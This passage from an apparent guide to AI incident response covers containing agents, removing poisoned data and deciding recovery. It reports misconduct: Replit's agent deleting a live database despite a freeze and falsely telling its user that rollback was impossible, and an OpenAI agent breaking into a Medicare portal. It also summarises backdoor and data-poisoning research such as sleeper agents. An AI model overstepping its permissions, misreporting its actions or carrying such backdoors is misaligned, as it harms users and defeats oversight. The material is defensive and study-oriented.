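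The retailer could use its contract with the developer to prepare for the next incident. O'Brien and colleagues recommend terms that let the developer restrict a model at short notice. A deployer also needs terms that place obligations on the developer, such as a deadline for answering fault reports and a guarantee that the previous version will stay available for some months after each update.

### When others have the weights

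O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with public weights from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A year later, Tech Policy Press (2024) likewise described a developer's ability to use these tools on such models as minimal or non-existent. The developer can take down the official download page and publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot filter, slow down or roll back a copy on somebody else's computer.

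When a model's weights are public, the companies that run copies of it can contain failures in those copies themselves. A retailer that had downloaded its model, for example, could return to an earlier version at any time because no provider could retire it. Public weights therefore make it easier for a careful deployer to contain a fault in its own service, but nearly impossible for a developer to stop strangers from misusing the model.

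Cloud companies are another possible point of control. O'Brien and colleagues argue that most large deployments run on rented computing clusters, whose owners could help detect a harmful deployment, identify the customer and shut it down. This could stop a company that serves a dangerous model to thousands of people, but not someone who runs one at home. Useful models can now run on home computers, and Willison wrote in November 2026 about running one with 27 billion parameters on a laptop. Cloud companies would also have to know more about what their customers run, which many businesses would resist.

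A public model can also make a private one harder to contain. In another of the 2023 scenarios, somebody leaks a capable model's weights, and people use it to write prompt injections that get past a second company's filters faster than the company can repair the filters. The second company considers keeping its model open to pre-approved customers, but the leaked model could help attackers break into those accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone. It then uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences.

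## Containing an AI agent that has already acted in outside systems

When a chatbot gives wrong answers, its owner can stop them by taking it offline. An agent also moves money, edits records and sends messages, and those effects remain after the model stops. Suppose the retailer lets its support assistant act as an agent that approves refunds, books couriers to collect goods and emails shoppers without asking anyone. If the assistant approves 300 refunds that the returns policy forbids, switching it off prevents more but doesn't reverse those 300.

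### What continues after the model stops

An AI agent's credentials stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them. The thief who stole tokens from the Drift chatbot in 2025 could use them without the chatbot. Revocation can also be delayed because some services accept a short-lived token without checking whether it is still approved. A token with an hour left may work for another hour after staff cancel the login behind it.

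Work that the agent has started can also continue after the agent is stopped. A refund may be waiting in a queue for a separate program to pay it with that program's own credential. The agent may also have scheduled a job for midnight or started sub-agents to do parts of the task.

Changes in other organisations' systems are the hardest to deal with. The retailer can correct its own order database, but it can't edit the payment company's records or the courier's schedule. It has to ask those companies to make the corrections, and they may not know that anything is wrong.

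### A containment sequence for agents

1. **Halt the process.** Stop the agent, its sub-agents and any program that would restart them. If it takes only seconds, copy the agent's memory and task list first.
2. **Revoke credentials and sessions.** Cancel every key, token and login the agent used, including any that it created.
3. **Cancel pending work.** Clear the agent's jobs from queues, schedules and automatic retries.
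4. **List every action.** Start with the tool logs, then compare them with the records of the systems the agent acted on.
5. **Warn the owners of those systems.** Tell them what the agent did, when, from which account, and what is still unknown.
6. **Reverse or compensate.** Undo what can be undone and make up for the rest as far as possible.

The order can change if responders can't find every copy of the agent, because revoking a shared credential may stop all the copies at once. When the harm isn't growing, halting the agent between two steps is safer, given Saul's warning about corrupted data. He also wants containment plans to include the consequences of doing nothing, which helps an engineer decide whether the delay is acceptable.

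Responders need a credential separate from the agent's, because once they revoke the agent's key, they can't use it to cancel the agent's queued actions. They shouldn't wait for a complete list of the agent's actions before warning any system owner who could still stop one of them.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. If an agent edits a file under version control, which keeps every past version, a developer can bring back yesterday's copy. But another program may have already run the faulty version, and restoring the file may not undo what that program did.

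An action is compensable if nobody can undo it directly but a second action can offset it. A completed payment is the usual example. The recipient has to send the money back, or the payer absorbs the loss.

Irreversible actions, such as disclosing data, can't be adequately remedied. The recipient can delete the message but can't be made to forget it, and may have copied it. Some leaked data can be made useless, as when a company replaces a leaked password within minutes, but a shopper can't easily change her home address after a chatbot reveals it.

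An action can change category over time. A refund is reversible while it is in the retailer's queue and compensable once it reaches a bank account. Speed therefore matters most for actions that are about to become harder to undo.

### The 300 refunds

At 9:00 a.m., a false help document makes the support assistant start approving refunds for non-returnable goods. It approves six a minute, at an average of $50 each. An engineer notices at 9:50, after 300 refunds worth $15,000. By then, the assistant has also used a sub-agent to book 120 courier collections and has emailed every shopper. Four of the emails contain another shopper's address.

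The engineer halts the assistant and the sub-agent, then revokes their payment and courier keys. Sixty refunds are still in the queue, and they would still be paid because the program that pays them has a separate key. She pauses the queue with an administrator's login and cancels the refunds.

The tool log shows 294 accepted refunds and six that timed out. The queue and the payment company's records show that the six also went through and only their confirmations were lost. A list based on the tool log alone, where the six look like failures, would have missed those shoppers.

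She phones the payment company before finishing the list, because it has accepted 90 refunds but not yet sent the money. She then asks the courier to cancel the collections that drivers haven't started.

| Action | Category when staff intervene | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 60 refunds in the retailer's queue | Reversible | Cancel them |
| 90 refunds held by the payment company | Reversible for a short time | Ask the company to stop them |
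| 150 refunds in shoppers' accounts | Compensable | Ask for repayment or absorb the loss |
| Courier collections | Reversible until a driver sets off | Cancel the rest and pay for wasted trips |
| Four disclosed addresses | Irreversible | Tell the people whose addresses leaked, and ask recipients to delete the emails |

Stopping the first 150 refunds saves $7,500. Recovering the other $7,500 may not be worth much effort. If the retailer asks the 150 shoppers who received that money to repay it, and 40% do, it collects $3,000. At $10 of staff time per request, it also spends $1,500 and annoys 150 customers. It might reasonably pursue only the largest payments.

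Reversal also creates new work. The 150 shoppers whose refunds staff stopped still have emails promising them money. The retailer has to correct those emails, but its lawyers should first check whether it must honour them, since Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's promise. People, or a simple program they have tested, should carry out the reversals, because the assistant may still be reading the false document and could repeat its mistake.

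### Replit's deleted database

An incident in July 2025 showed how unreliable an agent's own account of the damage can be. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was making an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

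Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent still had permission to alter the live database. A read-only credential would have prevented it from doing so.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit couldn't restore the database. He tried the platform's rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have treated a reversible action as irreversible and perhaps started rebuilding the records by hand. An agent's explanation of what it did is generated text and may be as wrong as anything else it writes, so responders should take their list of actions from logs and check for backups themselves.

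Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent could experiment without touching production data. It also started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans but not change code.

The deletion was comparatively easy to contain. Lemkin saw it soon afterwards, and Replit hosted both the agent and the database, so no one had to wait for an outside owner to learn of it before acting.

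### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system, and the government learned of it almost twelve weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. If OpenAI had halted the run after the failed attempt, the agent would not have reached the portal.

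OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company had begun the review because of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). By the time the team recorded the breach, halting the agent's run could no longer contain it. The urgent step was to close the weakness in the portal, which only its owner, the agency Services Australia, could do.

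On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency to say that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email contained much of what a system's owner needs to know, but it came late and went to an address for tip-offs from the public.

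| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | About 36 hours |
| Email to confirmation of the weakness | 5 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 9 days |
| Email to Services Australia first contacting OpenAI | 12 days |

OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. One reason to wait is that a vague warning can send an agency searching for a fault that doesn't exist, but OpenAI's team had already documented a particular portal. For at least 29 days, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency start fixing it.

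Services Australia lost time as well. Its staff checked the tip-off inbox only once a day, although its security operations centre worked around the clock. A phone call to the centre would probably have reached someone within minutes. When staff read the email, they treated it as a possible vulnerability and began confirming it. That is a sensible way to handle tips from strangers, but this tip was also an admission that somebody had already got in. An organisation can prepare for such messages by sending any report that someone has already gained access straight to the person on call.

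OpenAI's findings also needed checking against Services Australia's records, since OpenAI could see what its agent had requested, while Services Australia could look for changes left on its server. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on 24 September that the incident might have compromised three more government systems. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "at this stage" officials did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

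### The official response

Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman of OpenAI that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

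The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) found that OpenAI had engaged constructively after its first email, but that the timing and method of that disclosure were inadequate. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the government's incident processes to be well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident like this one. Technical staff were investigating a weak portal, but because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider early on the wider consequences of an AI company's agent breaking into a government system.

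PM&C recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time, including misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but the review itself created no reporting duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. Legislation could follow in 2027.

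A deadline that started when a company discovered a breach could have shortened the 29 or more days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. That would require monitoring that stops or flags a run while the agent is still acting.

### Building incident response into the agent

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested a way to contain such an agent within seconds. Their system, Agent Incident Response, adds rules to an agent's normal cycle of planning a step, using a tool and observing the result. Each rule consists of the tool that triggers it, a plain-language description of an incident, and instructions for containment and recovery.

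Under one rule, the agent checks its surroundings and recent actions after running code to see whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive files remain exposed, and ends the task. It then writes a second rule, called a guardrail. In later tasks, the guardrail blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders before the agent can carry it out.

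Xiao, Chen and Sun tested AIR on three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. They gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks and counted only those in which an agent caused an incident. People judged whether the response had worked. The percentages below are shares of all incidents across every category of risk, unless the table gives another base.

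| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and recovered | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 96% | All 122 incidents in the 7 categories where this was possible | 94% |
| Household robot | 143 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Browser | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

The code agent's perfect recovery score covers only 7 of its 25 categories. Xiao and colleagues considered remediation inapplicable to the other 18 because the incidents were irreversible. For example, AIR detected all 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online, but by then the files were public. AIR checks for incidents after each step, so it can't prevent the first irreversible action unless a guardrail already covers it.

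Removing the rules' specific instructions for containment and recovery lowered the robot's success rate from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. (The 98% excludes three incidents that AIR never detected.) The guardrails also reduced incidents when the agents repeated a sample of tasks. Among 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. Since the tasks were the same each time, this is better evidence that AIR prevents repeated failures than that it prevents unfamiliar ones.

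The checks slow the agents down. On average, deciding that an incident had occurred took 7 to 12 seconds, depending on the agent, and containment and recovery took another 11 to 26. Writing a guardrail took between 36 and 94 seconds. Safe tasks took 44% longer for the robot and 40% for the browser agent. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the delay with a simple filter that exempts harmless steps from the checks, or a smaller model that checks each step in parallel.

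AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. This is encouraging, but zero in 50 is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 6%, and the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks. The paper reports no false alarm rate for the code agent. The developers also wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, whereas a retailer would have to guess what might go wrong. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the detection rate for the code agent fell to 85%, and some rules required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file.

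AIR's main weakness for containment is that it depends on the agent that caused the incident. The support assistant approved 300 refunds because it relied on a false help document, and it might find nothing wrong if it checked its work against the same document. An agent under an attacker's control might ignore the check. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and propose passing low-confidence cases to a person or a separate checker. This would help only when the agent's confidence was low, and it might have been high for all 300 refunds.

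### Automatic containment or human approval

The main argument for automatic containment is speed, because at six refunds a minute, losses grow quickly while an engineer waits for permission. An automatic limit could pause the refund tool after 30 refunds in any ten minutes. The retailer normally issues about 250 refunds a day, so even a busy sale should rarely reach the limit. In this incident, it would have stopped the assistant after five minutes and prevented 270 wrongful refunds, worth $13,500.

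A false alarm would cost much less. If a mistaken pause costs $50 in overtime at the returns desk, the retailer could afford 270 of them for each incident like this one. However, the limit would miss a slower fault, such as the 40 strange refunds paid over eight hours, so the retailer still needs someone to investigate complaints and alerts.

Automatic measures are harder to justify when they can do lasting damage. Demanding repayment from every refund recipient might target shoppers whose refunds were valid, and deleting a suspicious agent's files might destroy evidence or a customer's work. A person should approve such steps, and Saul recommends basing that authority on the effect on the business as well as technical severity.

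Staff can also approve actions before the agent takes them, which is the only useful time if an action can't be undone. Reviewing all 250 daily refunds at a minute each would take more than four hours, and staff who approve nearly everything soon stop reading carefully. If only one refund in ten is above $200, reviewing just those takes 25 minutes. The retailer could let the assistant pay the smaller refunds without review, and block outgoing emails that contain an address other than the recipient's own.

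Any containment measure the retailer automates should run outside the assistant's control. The payment system can enforce a refund limit regardless of what the assistant does, as long as the assistant's credential can't change the limit. That credential also shouldn't give access to the backups.

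## Removing poisoned data and compromised model versions

A spending limit can stop the support assistant from approving hundreds of bad refunds, but the false help document that misled it is still in the retrieval store. Somebody has to remove the document and close the route it came in through.

Nelson and colleagues call this work eradication and define it as mitigating an incident's effects. After containment, a team may need to eliminate "persistence mechanisms and entry points", which let an attack survive and let attackers in. Their examples are deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and mitigating every vulnerability the attacker exploited. In an AI system, the cause can also survive as text a model reads or behavior it has learned.

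### What can persist in each layer

| Layer | What can persist | How to remove it | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | A false document and the index entries made from it | Delete the document and rebuild the index | A nightly import from the original source |
| Memory | A false statement saved from an earlier conversation | Delete the record, or reset the memory to an earlier date | A saved summary that repeats the statement |
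| System prompt | A harmful or outdated instruction | Correct every copy of the prompt | Old text left in the code |
| Fine-tune | Behavior learned from bad examples | Discard the fine-tune and train a new one on corrected examples | The bad examples, if they stay in the training folder |
| Checkpoint | Behavior learned after poison entered the data | Return to a checkpoint from before that date | Backup software that loads the newest checkpoint |
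| Base model | Behavior learned from poison that was there from the start | Remove the poison and retrain | Poison that nobody identified |

Staff can read a help document, memory record or prompt and delete the part that is wrong. They can't do this with a model's weights, because training spreads the effect of each example across a great many of them.

The retailer also needs to secure the entry point. If an outside seller uploaded the false returns page, the seller can upload it again after staff delete it. The retailer could require approval for any seller's page that the assistant will treat as shop policy.

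In CoSAI's sample playbook for an attack on an agent's memory, analysts compare the suspicious record with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel it. If the record has affected how the agent plans, they retrain the agent or reset its state. Deleting is safer than relabelling because the agent may keep reading a record marked "untrusted" unless the software excludes it. CoSAI also lists output filters under eradication. A filter that blocks false refund promises is useful, but it belongs under containment because the promises return if somebody switches it off.

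### Grok's discarded instructions

Responders have to know which part of an AI system caused a failure before they can remove the cause. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X in July 2025, xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software around the bot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. People could reasonably have suspected the model's training.

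According to xAI, the update had added discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. When users' posts contained extremist views, Grok echoed those views. xAI said it found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes. It then deleted the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

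Deleting the old code removed a persistence mechanism. If xAI had only reversed the update, a later release could have reintroduced the same lines.

xAI's ablations are better evidence about the cause than OpenAI got by adding an instruction against flattery to GPT-4o's prompt that April. If a fault disappears when engineers remove an instruction, the instruction was probably contributing to it. But xAI published no figures from its experiments, and the weights may also have contributed, since another model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions.

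The retailer could run a similar test on the support assistant by replaying the same saved conversations, first with the old and new prompts on one fine-tune, then with the old and new fine-tunes under one prompt. If the false promises depend on which fine-tune is used, editing the prompt won't remove their cause.

### Lineage and the day 40 poison

When the cause of a failure is in a model's weights, responders also have to find every model that inherited it. A model's lineage is the record of what went into it and what descends from it. Lineage can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each dataset or model to whatever it went into. A bill of materials may record some of these arrows.

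Suppose the retailer's provider trains a base model for 60 days and saves checkpoints on days 30, 45 and 60. Poisoned data enters the training dataset on day 40 and stays there. Two fine-tunes, including the retailer's, start from the day 45 checkpoint. The provider has also distilled the retailer's fine-tune by training a smaller model on its answers.

```
checkpoint 30 ---> checkpoint 45 ---> checkpoint 60
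                     ^    |
poison (day 40) -----+    +---> retailer's fine-tune ---> distilled model
                          |
                          +---> second fine-tune
```

The rule is to quarantine everything that the arrows reach from the poison.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 30 | Keep | The provider saved it before the poison arrived |
| Checkpoints 45 and 60 | Quarantine | Both include training on the poisoned dataset |
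| Both fine-tunes | Quarantine | Both started from checkpoint 45 |
| Distilled model | Quarantine | It learned from a quarantined model's answers |
| Data from before day 40, training code and tests | Keep | No arrow leads to them from the poison |
| The retailer's fine-tuning examples | Keep if people wrote them | A quarantined model may have written some of the answers |

Quarantine means taking a model out of service and preventing anyone from building on it. The provider should keep the files, because investigators may need them as evidence and engineers can use them to test a repair.

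To replace checkpoint 60, the provider has to clean the dataset, return to the day 30 checkpoint and repeat 30 days of training, which costs $1.5 million at $50,000 a day. The first nine of those days came before the poisoned data, but the provider has to repeat them because it has no checkpoint from the end of that period. A checkpoint saved at the end of day 39 would have cut the repeated training to 21 days and saved $450,000.

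Replacing checkpoint 45 takes 15 days, plus the time to repeat the fine-tuning, so the retailer doesn't have to wait 30 days. If the provider offers checkpoint 30 as a base, the retailer could have a new fine-tuned model sooner, but would lose whatever the model learned in the next 15 days of training.

All of this depends on when the first poisoned document arrived. If investigators later find that it arrived on day 28, the provider has to quarantine checkpoint 30 as well and restart training from scratch. The graph can also have missing arrows. CoSAI recommends tracking whether users' inputs enter later training data, since an attacker's chat message could become a training example. Developers also merge fine-tunes, so a model can have several parents. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which a malicious fine-tune kept its hidden behavior after being merged with a harmless one.

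### How much poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few bad documents lose their effect among billions of good ones. The study trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. It mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

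With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The researchers saw no successful attack with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

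The percentage of poisoned documents removed is therefore a poor measure of a cleanup. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and a filter removes 75% of them, the remaining 250 would still have been enough to poison the model in this experiment. The filter would have to remove 90% to leave only 100.

The same figures make it harder to decide what to do with checkpoint 45. Suppose the dataset contained 500 poisoned documents, and the model trained on them at an even rate from day 40 to day 60. By day 45, it would have trained on 125, which is more than the number that failed to create a backdoor but fewer than the number that succeeded, so the checkpoint might have no working backdoor. The provider should quarantine it anyway, because the threshold comes from one simple attack and could be lower for another.

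Souly and colleagues also continued training some poisoned models on clean data. These models had a different backdoor, which switched their output from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the long first stage on general text, would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

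In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset, then post-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters as agents on clean data. The backdoor survived and was strongest in the largest model. Without the trigger, the models almost never misbehaved, and their average scores on general ability tests were within a point of unpoisoned models' scores. Backdoors that developers add after pretraining can persist too. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which models trained to write insecure code when they saw a trigger still did so after safety training.

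These results suggest the retailer can't rely on its own fine-tuning to clean a poisoned base model. The decline Souly and colleagues saw is a reason to study longer clean training, but they don't say when a provider could safely stop.

### Tests of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, using less computing than retraining would. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under favorable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model used to judge whether film reviews were positive. In the main tests, the researchers poisoned 1.5% of the training data.

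No method matched retraining against every attack. The simplest method, further training on the clean data, did fairly well against an attack meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, raising it from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against attacks that changed the model's answers only for chosen inputs.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned data seems to move a model further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. It also seems to move the model in a direction that clean examples barely affect. They supported both ideas with experiments on much simpler models, so the explanation is less certain than the failures.

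The usual check on unlearning was also misleading. It uses a model's errors to guess whether a particular example was in the training data, and by that measure most methods looked successful. But when the researchers added a faint random pattern to some training examples, they still found its trace in the model after unlearning.

*MUBox* (2025) found that success in removing poison from an image classifier varied significantly with the type of attack and its setting. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned and retrained models can be told apart even when all the data is clean, so a difference between them is not always a sign of leftover poison. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured the attacks' harmful effects directly.

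In a real incident, responders will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Retraining without the known bad examples failed even when 80% of them had been identified, because the remaining ones corrupted the new model in the same way. Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that weakens the parts of a model most associated with the bad examples, removed one simple backdoor with only 10% of them identified. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined this method in *Potion*, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

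So a repair that takes little compute can sometimes work better than retraining on data that still contains poison. A provider can also combine the two approaches. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a way to trace an input that the model gets wrong back to the training examples responsible, then retrain without them. The method worked against three attacks on image models. For the provider in the example, it might find poison that a search for suspicious text had missed, but it may not work as well on a large language model.

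### Traits in seemingly unrelated data

The distilled model raises a different problem, because the provider might inspect every answer it learned from and find nothing wrong. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental design in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. A "student" model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. When the researchers later ask for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says cats. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues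 found that it could also transmit misaligned behavior.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model answered "wolves" 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. Before training, it gave that answer 9% of the time.

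A dataset that did no harm in one training run could still cause trouble in the next. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would best explain a set of number lists generated by a teacher model. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they recovered named the animal the teacher favored. The method also worked on data that had left the student model unchanged, and when they altered how the student trained, the trait sometimes appeared.

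Their method gives responders a way to inspect such data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports another promising signal in the gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to a model. Ordinary filters may do much worse. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers and passed a hidden attitude between different families of models. They applied 11 defences to the data, including having another model reword every answer, but none reliably removed the attitude. The attack's success depended on the poison's share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered. Adding clean data might therefore weaken the *Phantom Transfer* attack but have almost no effect on the kind Souly and colleagues studied.

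The lineage graph should therefore have an arrow from a model to any dataset it helped write. If the quarantined fine-tune wrote half of the answers in the retailer's past returns chats, the retailer should train the replacement on the half that staff wrote, even if the other half looks fine. It should test the replacement with the system prompts from both training and live service, since a trait may show up under only one of them.

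### Whether only retraining can show that weights are clean

These experiments support an argument that eradication from weights can be shown only by retraining:

1. A poisoned model can behave normally until it meets its trigger, so passing tests doesn't show that the poison is gone.
2. No cheaper method reliably removes the influence of poisoned data.
3. A model trained from scratch on clean data can't have learned anything from the poison.

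Tests for a backdoor are least informative when nobody knows the trigger. If responders have the poisoned documents, they can often find the trigger in them and test it. If they try it in 3,000 varied conversations after a repair and the model never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in conversations of that kind is below about 0.1%. This is good evidence about that backdoor, but not about a second one whose documents they never found. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model sometimes detected their attack, but did worse when the attack needed a trigger.

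The evidence against unlearning methods that need less compute than retraining comes mostly from small models and image classifiers, and Selective Synaptic Dampening succeeded in one setting where retraining failed. Unlearning could therefore work, but it is hard to know when it has. Responders would have to test the repaired model, and the tests can miss the same problems as before.

Retraining avoids that difficulty because the evidence is in the training data. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, states the usual view that retraining without someone's data fully removes its influence but takes a lot of computation. This holds only if all of the data has been removed. A provider that has found only 80% of the poison can spend $1.5 million on retraining and train the backdoor in again. Text from before day 40 is free of this attack's poison, but someone else may have poisoned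 it earlier.

Retraining gives the best available evidence that a known poison is gone, if the provider can document where the remaining data came from. Without that record, a retrained model needs the same tests as a repaired one.

Whether retraining a compromised model is justified depends on how dangerous the compromise is. Security teams already make a similar choice about hardware. Nelson and colleagues say that replacing the hardware of every compromised system may be necessary after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose methods remain partly unknown. Few firms would do that for an ordinary virus. Retraining is easier to justify for an agent that might run an attacker's commands than for a chatbot that produces gibberish when a prompt contains a rare phrase.

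The retailer can't retrain the base model, but it can move the support assistant to a model that doesn't descend from checkpoint 45 and ask the provider to confirm in writing which checkpoint and data the replacement came from. If the provider can't confirm this, the retailer could limit the assistant to delivery questions and remove its refund tool while looking for another supplier.

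## Deciding when an AI system has recovered and the incident can close

Suppose the retailer finds a clean replacement model and fine-tunes it. Staff are still answering every question about returns, and the manager who pays their overtime wants the support assistant back at once. The retailer has to decide whether the assistant is ready, how long to watch it closely once it is back in use, and when the incident is over. If it treats these as one decision, it will probably forget the shoppers it still owes money.

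### Four decisions

| Decision | Who should take it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start recovery (RS.MA-05) | The person leading the response | The known harm has stopped, handlers have saved the evidence, and the fallback can carry the load |
| Return the assistant to service (RC.RP-05) | The manager who owns the assistant, if the engineer who tested it agrees | Test results within limits set beforehand |
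| End heightened monitoring | The engineer who runs the monitoring | Enough live conversations without the failure |
| Close the incident (RC.RP-06) | A senior manager who doesn't answer for the assistant's sales | Remedies paid, reports filed, and an owner for each remaining risk |

Nelson and colleagues recommend considering how much disruption recovery will cause before starting it. They also allow recovery to begin during the response, so engineers can test the new fine-tune while handlers are still tracing shoppers.

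Revision 3 recommends watching restored systems to check that the restoration was adequate, but it doesn't say for how long and has no separate outcome for ending heightened monitoring. CoSAI's example table of roles has no entry for putting a model back into service. The retailer should decide in advance who will make that decision, because the manager losing sales will be tempted to accept weak evidence that the model has recovered.

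### What "normal" means for a model

Nelson and colleagues describe recovery as restoring systems to normal operations and confirming that they function normally. That was easy to check for the clerk's workstation, which had to match its disk image and run the accounts software.

An earlier version of a model may have the same flaw, as the version before OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did. Also, no one fully specifies a model's normal behavior. The retailer has a written returns policy, but probably nothing on how the assistant should answer an angry shopper who was given a coat and has no receipt.

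The retailer therefore has to set its own limits. It might accept a false refund promise in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, down from about 1 in 500 during the incident. It also needs a minimum standard of usefulness, because an assistant that refuses to discuss returns would meet the limit on false promises. For example, the new version might have to resolve as many returns questions without staff help as the old one did.

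### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* trials with no failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

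A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 trials without a failure, or about 30,000. After only 3,000 such trials, the assistant could still be making almost five false promises a day.

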